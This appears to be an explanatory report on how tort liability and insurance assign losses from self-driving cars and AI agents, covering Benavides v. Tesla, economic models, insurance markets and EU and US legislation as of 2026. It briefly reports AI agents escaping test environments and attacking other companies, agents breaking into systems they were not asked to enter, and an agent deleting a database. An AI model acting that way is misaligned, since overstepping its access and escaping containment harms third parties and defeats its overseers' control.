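| Britain | The car's insurer | The car caused the accident while driving itself |
| Germany | The keeper, through insurance | The car's operation caused the harm |
| United States, outside no-fault states | The driver or manufacturer that the victim successfully sues, or its insurer | The driver was careless, or the product was defective |

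The American approach makes the victim pay more of the cost of investigating. A badly injured person may find a lawyer willing to examine a manufacturer's software, but few lawyers would do that if the only damage were a broken bicycle.

### Shared control in *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's limit of 45 mph. When he dropped his phone and reached down for it, the car went through a junction at 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

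The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, lists facts that the two sides largely agreed on. McGee knew that stopping at signs was his job, and in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. But the car had detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, and it didn't sound a warning about them or brake. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and similar roads, but Tesla let them turn it on elsewhere.

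Tesla also had information about McGee that could have helped it act long before the crash. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for not paying attention. He would often pull over, put the car into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but didn't significantly restrict his use of the system. Locking him out for longer would probably have cost Tesla little, since the system already detected his inattention. So although McGee may have been the cheapest cost avoider in the last five seconds, Tesla may have been the cheapest during the preceding three months.

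The victims' side argued that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled.

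Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the verdict requires Tesla to pay $42.6 million to compensate the victims and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

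The punitive damages greatly increase Tesla's incentive to prevent harm. If $42.6 million is 33% of the victims' losses, those losses total about $129 million. Without punitive damages, Tesla would save only 33 cents for every dollar of harm it prevented. With them, it would save about $1.88. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla would still pay about $1.32 per dollar of harm under the smaller award. These figures assume that courts would treat every similar crash the same way, which is unlikely.

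Business groups also want the verdict reversed. They argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They warn that a company that adds one new safety feature may now have to pay for leaving out others, so it may decide not to add any. They also point out that cars designed to brake for obstacles outside the lane could stop for hazards that aren't there.

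This is a reasonable worry about technology that was still unreliable. Florida law takes this into account by judging a product against what was technically possible when the company made it. The argument is less convincing when applied to blocking the feature on unsuitable roads, because Tesla had already told drivers not to use it there.

It may also matter that the victims were bystanders, whom a manufacturer can hardly blame for not reading the manual. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the person suing was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury didn't blame Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes *Benavides* as the first of these cases with a third-party victim. Two trials with such different facts can't establish a pattern.

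### Charging the manufacturer when nobody was careless

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2022) propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability for accidents involving robots, including self-driving cars. Careless operators pay for the accidents they cause, and careless victims bear their own losses. The manufacturer pays when neither the operator nor the victim was careless.

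This rule is much like the earlier one, which made the developer pay unless a deployer had failed to supervise. It gives operators and victims a reason to be careful, and it gives the manufacturer a reason to prevent the accidents that their care would not.

The rule's weakness is that real people are often careless. Applied literally to *Benavides*, it would make McGee pay for everything and leave Tesla no financial reason to act on his 23 strikeouts. If careless users contribute to 90% of a system's accidents, the manufacturer pays for only the other 10% under the rule, and gains little by making the system harder to misuse. Dividing the loss by fault, as the Florida jury did, gives the manufacturer some reason to prevent foreseeable misuse.

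### How liability affects the move from drivers to software

A liability rule for autonomous cars can also affect whether people buy them. *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models a market in which one manufacturer sells fully autonomous cars and may invest in making them cheaper to keep safe. Drivers choose between buying one and driving themselves. In this model, strict liability for both human drivers and manufacturers generally works better than negligence for both.

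For example, suppose careful driving takes effort that a driver values at $600 a year, and the driver still causes $400 a year of expected harm to others. A manufacturer can keep an autonomous car safe for $500 a year, and the car causes $100 of expected harm. Switching therefore cuts the total cost from $1,000 to $600, a gain of $400. If everyone takes reasonable care and we ignore the cost of building the car, the rules give these results:

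| Rule for drivers | Rule for manufacturer | Most a driver would pay to switch | Manufacturer's cost | Manufacturer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strict liability | $1,000 | $600 | $400 |
| Negligence | Negligence | $600 | $500 | $100 |
| Negligence | Strict liability | $600 | $600 | $0 |
| Strict liability | Negligence | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |

Only strict liability for both makes the manufacturer's profit equal to the gain to society. Under negligence for both, careful drivers owe nothing for the harm they cause, so they won't pay extra for a car that causes less.

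The same is true of research, as Shavell argued. A careful manufacturer that is liable only for negligence gains nothing when a new method prevents harm.

The normal rule in the United States, as De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues describe it, is roughly negligence for drivers and strict liability for manufacturers. In this example, that rule leaves the manufacturer with no profit from a much safer car. Similarly, if a company pays for harm by human employees only when they are careless, but a developer pays for all harm by its AI agents, some companies may keep using people where agents would be safer. The reverse rule, strict liability for drivers and negligence for manufacturers, has the opposite problem. If the autonomous car caused $550 of harm, switching to it would raise the total cost to $1,050, yet the manufacturer would still earn $500.

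Even with strict liability for both, an owner who has paid for the car and owes nothing for its accidents may use it too much. De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues suggest making the user pay the state after an accident, on top of what the manufacturer pays the victim. A company that charges by the mile, or a developer that charges by the task, could instead build the cost of accidents into its fees.

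The case for strict liability is also weaker if victims can do a lot to avoid accidents, because a negligence rule gives them more reason to be careful. Under the model, strict liability is therefore the better rule while the technology is developing, and negligence is better once it is mature.

### When the user stops paying attention

Liability is harder to assign for cars that still need human help, because people tend to stop watching a system that usually works. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) illustrates this with an example, restated here in dollars, in which stepping in costs users $40 of effort each time. A more autonomous system needs their help less often, but they are less attentive and do more harm when it does need them.

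| System | Chance that the user must step in | Harm if they do | Expected harm | Total cost, including effort and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $10 | $10 | $50 |
| Partly autonomous | 60% | $20 | $12 | $41 |
| Highly autonomous | 20% | $30 | $6 | $39 |

Although the partly autonomous system causes more harm than having no system, it saves enough effort to lower the total cost. The highly autonomous system is best. But if users pay for the harm, the manufacturer earns more from the partly autonomous system, because it costs $20 less to develop and the manufacturer can't charge everyone $20 more for the highly autonomous one.

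If the manufacturer pays for the harm and sells to everyone, it prefers the highly autonomous system. But a quarter of users in the example don't consider the harm they might do, so they don't value avoiding liability. The manufacturer can earn more by raising the price from $32 to $42 and selling only to the other three-quarters. More liability for the manufacturer can therefore lead to better technology that fewer people use.

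The example leaves out an option that makes this problem worse. By the same arithmetic, the manufacturer would earn most by selling the partly autonomous system for $26 to the three-quarters who consider the harm. Strict liability would then reduce adoption without improving the technology.

In a fuller version of the model, users can try to stay attentive, and those who understand the danger try harder when they bear more of the liability. This is a reason to leave the user with some liability while the system still needs human help. But liability doesn't help with users who don't realise they have stopped paying attention. For them, the British requirement that the car cope when the user doesn't respond seems more useful.

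### Waymo, where both rules name one company

In Waymo's driverless taxis, the passenger has almost no control. Waymo develops the driving system, runs the taxi service and collects the fares, so it is both developer and deployer. It can see how its cars behave and change the software across the fleet, which makes it the cheapest cost avoider for most crashes its cars cause. It can also spread the losses. If it provided half a million rides a week, $10 million a year in damages would add about 38 cents to the cost of each ride.

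Waymo has found in its own analysis that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

But Waymo has had to recall its software several times, including in 2024 after a car hit a utility pole, in May 2025 after cars hit gates and chains, and in December 2025 after cars passed stopped school buses. Cars that share software can make the same mistake, the kind of correlated risk Franzoni warned about, although one update can also correct it in all of them.

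Waymo's low crash rate may not be due to liability. The company can expect to pay for many of the crashes it causes, but its analysis compares its cars with human drivers, not with the cars of a similar company that doesn't have to pay. Software doesn't get drunk or tired, so it might have fewer crashes under any liability rule. Waymo also has other reasons to be careful, since regulators can restrict its service even if nobody has been hurt, and a serious crash could frighten away passengers.

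The driver studies could compare states that changed their laws with states that didn't. That comparison would be harder with Waymo, because a company that uses much the same software everywhere would probably respond to one state's stricter law by making its cars safer in every state. The difference between states would then be small even if the law had worked. The same problem would affect any attempt to measure how one state's liability law changes an AI model sold worldwide.

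## Insurance, limited assets and losses too large to pay

Waymo can probably pay for any crash its cars cause. But if an AI developer's agents disabled a country's payment systems, the developer might owe far more than it owns. Economists call a person or company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1% chance that its agents will cause outsiders $50 billion of harm. A safety measure costing $100 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. This would reduce expected harm by 0.005 × $50 billion = $250 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than $5 billion, so the measure would reduce its own expected loss by only 0.005 × $5 billion = $25 million a year, and the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

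Neither rule works when the loss exceeds what the developer can pay. Making the developer liable doesn't lead it to prevent the harm, even if it is the cheapest cost avoider. It also can't spread a loss over its customers once it is bankrupt, even if it has millions of them. Its victims would get at most 10 cents for each dollar they lost. Before the disaster, the developer's prices would reflect only $50 million a year of expected liability instead of $500 million, so people would use its agents too much.

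Negligence works slightly better than strict liability here. If reasonable care includes the measure, a developer that buys it owes nothing if harm still occurs. Buying it therefore saves the developer its whole expected liability of $50 million, but only $25 million under strict liability. Neither saving justifies spending $100 million. For the measure to be worth its cost, the developer would need at least $10 billion in assets under negligence and at least $20 billion under strict liability.

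Limited assets can also encourage precautions, as the economist Randolph Beard pointed out, because victims can't later collect money already spent on safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that this effect matters little when the disaster is unlikely. In this example, it saves the developer only another $500,000 a year.

Small deployers have the same problem with much smaller accidents. In the earlier example, $1,000 of supervision a year halves a deployer's 1% chance of causing a $500,000 loss, which prevents $2,500 of expected harm. But a deployer with only $100,000 to lose would save just $500 in expected liability, so it doesn't buy the supervision. It may be the cheapest cost avoider for these accidents, but a larger award wouldn't change its decision, because it can't pay the full $500,000 anyway. A big company could do the same by running its riskiest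 agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

Under Hay and Spier's rule, the developer would pay whatever this deployer can't. Supervision would then save the developer $2,000 a year, more than enough to fund a discount for supervising. This works well if the developer has enough money and can see what its customers do. Otherwise, the law could require the deployer to buy insurance.

### When insurance keeps a firm careful

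Compulsory insurance gives the victim someone who can pay. It also turns an unlikely future loss into a yearly premium, which bankruptcy law doesn't help the firm avoid. Whether this makes the firm more careful depends on the terms of the insurance policy.

Suppose the deployer with $100,000 has to buy $500,000 of cover. If we ignore the insurer's own expenses, different policies give it these incentives:

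| Terms of the policy | What the deployer saves by supervising | Does it spend $1,000 on supervision? |
|---|---|---|
| The premium falls if the deployer supervises | $2,500 | Yes |
| Everyone pays the same premium | $0 | No |
| Everyone pays the same premium, and the deployer pays the first $100,000 of a loss | $500 | No |
| The insurer pays nothing if the deployer didn't supervise | $1,000 | It makes no difference |

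With a flat premium, insurance makes the deployer less careful than no insurance would. To make supervision worthwhile, the deductible, the part of each loss that the insured firm pays itself, would have to be over $200,000, which is more than this deployer owns. An insurer's refusal to pay for careless firms works better for firms with more to lose, but it leaves the victim with a claim against a deployer that can't pay. Britain avoids this problem for self-driving cars by making the insurer pay the victim first.

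Adjusting the premium works best here, but an insurer can't learn enough from a small firm's accident record, so it would have to inspect the firm's settings and logs. If an inspection costs $1,000 a year, it and the $1,000 of supervision together cost $2,000 and prevent $2,500 of harm. If an inspection costs $2,000, the total is $3,000, which is more than the harm prevented.

Insurers sometimes make their customers safer. Trout describes how American car insurers funded crash research, rated how well cars protect people and lobbied for compulsory airbags. But other insurers have helped their customers avoid lawsuits instead of accidents. Some coached employers on defending discrimination claims more than on preventing discrimination, and some cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept damaging findings secret. An insurer could advise a deployer to record less of what its agents do. Trout thinks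 clear, strict liability reduces this problem, because legal manoeuvring helps less when the victim doesn't have to prove fault.

### When Texas made oil producers buy cover

Some of the best evidence that compulsory cover can make up for a company's lack of assets comes from oil and gas. A company that abandons a well without plugging it may leave the state to pay for the work, and a small company can escape the bill by going bankrupt. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring producers to have a bond or similar guarantee, so that someone else would pay if they couldn't. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of this guarantee depended on a producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

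Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects of the requirement. Starting in March 2002, each producer had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare the output of producers that already had to comply with the output of those that didn't yet.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* estimates that 28.3% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry in the first year of the requirement, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7%.

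The remaining results are for the smallest 80% of producers, except for blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well:

| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
|---|---|
| Abandoned wells per site left by departing producers | 76% fewer |
| Violations of water protection rules | 33% fewer |
| Oil and gas output | About 5% less |
| Blowouts across Texas, per active drilling rig | 69% fewer, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

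This pattern fits the judgment-proof explanation. Large producers already had enough to lose, so the requirement gave them little new reason to be careful. Some of the improvement came from the worst producers leaving. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

The blowout figures are the weakest evidence because Boomhower couldn't reliably link blowouts to individual producers, so they can't show that small producers caused the fall in blowouts. But the Louisiana comparison makes a nationwide change a less likely explanation, and the other rules Texas changed at about the same time were mostly procedural.

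Compulsory cover can also drive out firms worth keeping. In *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D* (2025), Arscott opposed a New Mexico proposal to require $150,000 of cover for each inactive or low-producing well. Some producers can provide a guarantee only by depositing cash. If they could otherwise earn 10% on that money, they would lose $15,000 a year for each well. Arscott was testifying for an oil producers' association, but he quotes Boomhower making the same point, that a bond requirement "can inefficiently exclude some firms."

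Plugging a well is a routine job, so whoever guarantees the work can estimate its cost. The evidence from Texas therefore applies best to small deployers whose agents cause fairly common losses, and less well to a developer that might cause a kind of disaster nobody has seen before.

### Whether insurers could supervise the largest developers

Trout argues in a 2025 paper that insurance can reduce harm overall, even though it can make firms less careful. It can help most where firms would otherwise be too careless and the insurer can observe and influence what they do. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the answer, though the company didn't fund the research. For AI, Trout sees the most potential for insurance in preventing rare, very large accidents that hurt third parties, because customers put less pressure on firms to prevent these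 and managers easily ignore small chances of disaster.

Trout was surprised to find that limited assets probably aren't the main problem for the largest AI companies. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed more money from their investors after a disaster, and many smaller startups would probably have gone bankrupt. These judgments are based on the companies' finances in mid-2025, which have since changed.

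This argument is convincing for a $20 billion loss, but a much larger disaster could still exceed what a large company can pay. Insurance can reduce that problem but not remove it. Suppose the developer with $5 billion has to buy $20 billion of cover, and the premium matches the risk. The $100 million safety measure would then save it $100 million in premiums and $25 million in its own expected losses, so it would buy the measure. It still wouldn't buy an equally effective measure that cost $200 million, even though the measure would be worth $250 million to society.

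Trout thinks other problems matter more. Developers are racing for customers, and rivals can copy safety research without paying for it. One company's disaster could also damage the whole industry's reputation. The company that builds the most powerful agents fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger, a form of the winner's curse. An insurer could help by charging the company now for a disaster that its managers don't expect. A single insurer covering every large developer could also fund safety research that each of them would rather leave to the others.

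Trout therefore suggests requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes only, through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the firms it covers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by setting up its own insurance company, because the risk would then stay with the developer.

Setting the premium would be the hardest part. Trout finds that insurers can generally price dangers they have identified but struggle with those nobody has thought of. If the insurer can't tell how much the $100 million measure reduces the risk, it won't lower the premium. The developer would then save only $25 million by buying the measure, the same as it would without insurance. The proposal therefore works only if someone can measure how dangerous a model is.

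### The nuclear model

The United States has regulated liability for nuclear accidents in a similar way since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Nuclear plant operators must carry insurance, and their total liability is capped. If an accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance will pay, the other operators have to contribute, even though their reactors were not involved.

A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covers harm to outsiders, and its engineers inspect the plants. Operators insure other kinds of losses through a mutual, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. This industry body does its own inspections and shares good practice. When one company kept ignoring the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the government regulator, which led to the removal of two top executives.

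In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a limit, would have to carry insurance, and would be the only party victims could sue.

Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay for harm. A legal limit on liability would give them more at stake than they have now if it were set well above what they own and they had to insure up to it. Trout suggests that a limit much above $200 billion would do little to increase care. But if commercial insurers can provide only about $20 billion of cover, someone else has to guarantee the rest. Trout expects the government to help with losses that private insurers can't cover.

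Making only the developer liable would reduce lawsuits and let insurers concentrate their money on one party. But under that rule, a deployer that gave an agent unrestricted control of a power grid would owe its victims nothing. Trout replies that deployers can do less to prevent harm as agents become more autonomous. Deployers may have less influence over how such agents plan, but they still decide what the agents can reach, as the deletion of PocketOS's database showed. It would be better to let the insurer pay the victims and then recover money from a reckless deployer.

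Sharing losses across the industry also changes each company's incentives. Suppose ten developers agree to split any $50 billion loss equally, so that each pays $5 billion. A developer that buys the $100 million measure saves itself $25 million a year and saves the other nine a combined $225 million. It still has no reason to buy the measure alone, but the others have a strong reason to insist on it or help pay for it. Nuclear operators can press each other this way because inspectors can visit every plant. AI developers would have to let inspectors examine training methods they want to hide from competitors.

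### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should add punitive damages when an AI system causes an accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still had money, since it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

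In the example, the developer can't pay $45 billion of the $50 billion loss. At a 1% chance per year, ordinary damages therefore leave out $450 million a year of expected harm. Suppose the same dangerous behaviour also causes nine smaller accidents a year, each costing $1 million. If courts added $50 million to each award, the developer would pay the missing $450 million. A $100 million measure that halved both the small accidents and the risk of disaster would then save the developer about $255 million a year, so the developer would pay for it.

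A court would have to estimate the likelihood and cost of a disaster that had never happened. It would also have to change or work around existing law. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, a requirement that Weil would drop. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, but in this example they are fifty times the compensation.

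A more basic problem is one that Chen and Hua found with extra damages for ordinary accidents, which don't reward a developer for reducing only the risk of disaster. A measure that halved that risk alone would still save the developer just $25 million. Weil would base the award on how closely the small accident was connected to the larger danger, which would help only if courts could judge that connection. Developers would also have $50 million at stake in each small accident, which would give them a reason to settle it quietly.

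Some near misses don't injure anyone enough to start a lawsuit, so they wouldn't lead to punitive damages, even though they may be the best warning of a disaster. For example, Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped test environments and attacked other companies, without any reported damage.

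Trout suggests the government could instead charge developers a premium for disasters too large for private insurers. This would work much like a tax on risk. The government would need the same difficult estimate of the danger, but it could collect the money without waiting for an accident and spend it on safety.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Most businesses don't have an insurance policy written for AI agents. They depend on older kinds of insurance, which may or may not cover what an agent does.

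| Type of policy | What it may cover | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries and damage to physical property | Deleted records may not count as physical property |
| Technology errors and omissions | Claims that a carelessly built agent gave wrong information or wrote faulty code | The harm may not come from anyone's carelessness |
| Cyber | Recovery, lost business, investigations and legal costs after a security incident | An agent using access that its deployer gave it may not count as a security incident |
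| Specialist AI cover | Poor performance, false answers and copyright claims | It may not cover an agent that damages a stranger's systems |

As of August, cyber insurers were mostly explaining how their existing policies applied to AI, not refusing to cover it, according to Claims Journal's interviews with analysts and eight insurance executives. QBE, for example, said its cyber policies would still pay if an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident. But some insurers were discussing excluding losses that one model causes at many companies at once. Some might also not treat an agent's costly decision as a cyber loss if the agent had worked as designed.

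Concern about a common failure is reasonable, because a single $50 billion disaster would cost more than three times what the whole global cyber insurance market was worth in 2025, which was nearly $15 billion. Munich Re, which also sells specialist AI cover, expects the market to reach about $28 billion by 2030.

Exclusions are more common in other kinds of policy. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions insurance. Many other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a report warning that this could lead to disputes over claims. American courts usually read unclear wording in the customer's favour, which gives insurers a reason to write explicit exclusions. John Doyle, head of the insurance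 broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

When an insurer excludes AI from a rich deployer's policy, the deployer has to pay for its agents' accidents itself, which may make it more careful. A poor deployer can't pay, so an exclusion does less to change its behaviour and leaves its victims with almost nothing. If the marketing firm had few assets and its policy excluded AI, the online shop would have to rely on its own insurance or try to show that the developer was liable.

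Some new insurers want to supervise agents as well as pay for their accidents. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in October. It plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Monitoring would let Harbor observe precautions directly instead of waiting for accidents, and Harbor would lose money if the monitoring failed. But $10 million would pay for only twenty of the $500,000 accidents in the running example, so Harbor would need much more money to insure many deployers that use the same model.

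## How laws, bills and contracts now assign the loss

An insurer needs to know who would have to pay for an AI agent's accidents before it can price cover for them. In late 2026, who pays depends on where the harm happens and often on a contract the victim has never seen.

### The EU makes manufacturers pay for defects

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

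The victim still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Traynor noted in *Escola* how hard this is when the company holds all the evidence. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right.

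Suppose a software firm builds a booking agent on another company's model and sells it under its own name. If a flaw in the model injures someone, the victim can claim the full amount from either company, and no contract can take away that claim. The company that pays can seek a contribution from the other.

A business that only uses an agent isn't a manufacturer, so the Product Liability Directive doesn't make it pay. Victims who think a deployer gave its agent too much access have to rely on national law, which usually means proving negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's carelessness led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. EU law therefore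 does more to help victims sue the developer than the deployer, even where the deployer could have prevented the accident more cheaply.

The online shop in the running example would probably get nothing under the directive, which allows only individuals to claim and excludes data used for professional purposes. A family could claim if a defective agent wiped its photographs, but a company couldn't claim for lost order records. So the directive adds little to a developer's incentive to prevent harm to other businesses, which may be the most common kind of harm agents do to outsiders.

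A developer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. The defence weakens one of the main advantages of strict liability, which is that it rewards companies for looking for unknown dangers.

The directive mostly follows enterprise liability. Its preamble justifies liability without fault as a fair way to divide the risks of modern technology. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into its own product, the manufacturer pays for harm caused by the software's defects.

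### California rules out blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

The marketing firm couldn't escape liability by pointing out that its agent chose to enter the shop's site, but the shop would still have to prove that the firm was careless or that the agent was a defective product. Even if the shop proved carelessness, it might not recover its losses, because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases between strangers.

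AB 316 bars one defense that could have left the loss with the victim, and leaves existing law to determine who pays. It adopts neither the cheapest cost avoider rule nor the best risk spreader rule. If both the developer and the marketing firm were at fault, California law would generally let the shop collect all of its financial losses from either. Whichever paid more than its share could then recover the difference from the other.

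Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that covers discrimination claims in which an automated system influenced an important decision. The law divides the loss between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. No American state has made companies strictly liable for AI products by statute.

### Three proposals in Congress

On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language news report, describes separate tests for the two parties:

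- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and didn't take reasonable measures to prevent it.
- An operator, who may be a deployer or a user, would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking.

Both could face criminal penalties as well as civil claims. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's plan slightly differently, as liability for reckless design and deployment. Recklessness is usually harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable measures, so the difference could decide many cases.

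Reports also differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the legislation only as announced.

The bill is closest to the cheapest cost avoider rule, because each party pays for failing to deal with a danger it could have controlled. But its test for operators gives them a reason not to look into the dangers, because a marketing firm that never asks whether its agent might break into other people's systems can truthfully say that it didn't know. The bill also covers only hacking, so a victim might have no claim under it if an agent deleted data using access that someone had given it.

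Murphy wants executives to face prison in serious cases. The threat of prison might influence the managers of a company that can't afford to pay for the harm it causes, whereas larger damages wouldn't.

In early October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The draft proposes strict liability, so developers would have to pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

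Making the developer pay for harm that comes from training is close to what Calabresi and Hirschoff recommended. When a deployer's carelessness causes the accident, this works well only if the developer can recover the money or charge careless customers more.

A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is also a discussion draft. It appears to be the legislation described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

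The word "unintended" could divide responsibility sensibly. A criminal who tells an agent to rob a bank intends the result and would remain responsible for it. The marketing firm's employee asked only for prices, so the developer would pay for the break-in at the shop. But courts would have to decide what counts as unintended when a user gives a vague instruction, such as to get the data "however you can."

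| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who pays the victim | Who can recover from whom | Main principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies to products put on the market after 9 December | The manufacturer of the product or of a defective part | Liable manufacturers from one another | Enterprise liability, but only for defects |
| California AB 316 | In force | Anyone liable under existing law | Defendants at fault from one another | Neither, since it only removes a defence |
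| Hawley–Murphy bill | Announced, not law | A developer or operator that fails its test | Depends on the final text and on contracts | Cheapest cost avoider |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | The developer | Depends on the final text and on contracts | Both, if the danger comes from training |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The developer, for unintended actions | Depends on the final text and on contracts | Both, if the danger comes from training |

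An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, treats developers and deployers separately. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the bill would extend liability to deployers that substantially alter or misuse an AI system. States could keep stronger protections that fit the bill's principles, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

State legislators can also copy model bills. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted one that treats the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) as its manufacturer, unless someone else substantially alters the model in a way the developer couldn't foresee. The victim could collect the full amount from any liable company in the chain, and each company's final share would depend on how much it contributed to the harm.

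The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a separate model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It treats frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, a legal category that includes blasting. One reason it gives is that a catastrophe could be too large for any victim or deployer to absorb or insure. This risk-spreading argument is limited, because a large enough catastrophe would also be too much for the developer.

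### Lawsuits instead of new safety rules

The Trump administration has said it would rather rely on liability than on new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate," as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. Trump has added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

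Existing law doesn't clearly make developers pay for harm done by their agents. Eastland found that few precedents establish who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful a developer has to be. The federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent broke into a system that nobody told it to enter. The law professor Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for near misses, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

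Uncertainty like this can be worse than a clear rule that assigns the loss to the wrong party. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa found that it can lead both parties to take too little care.

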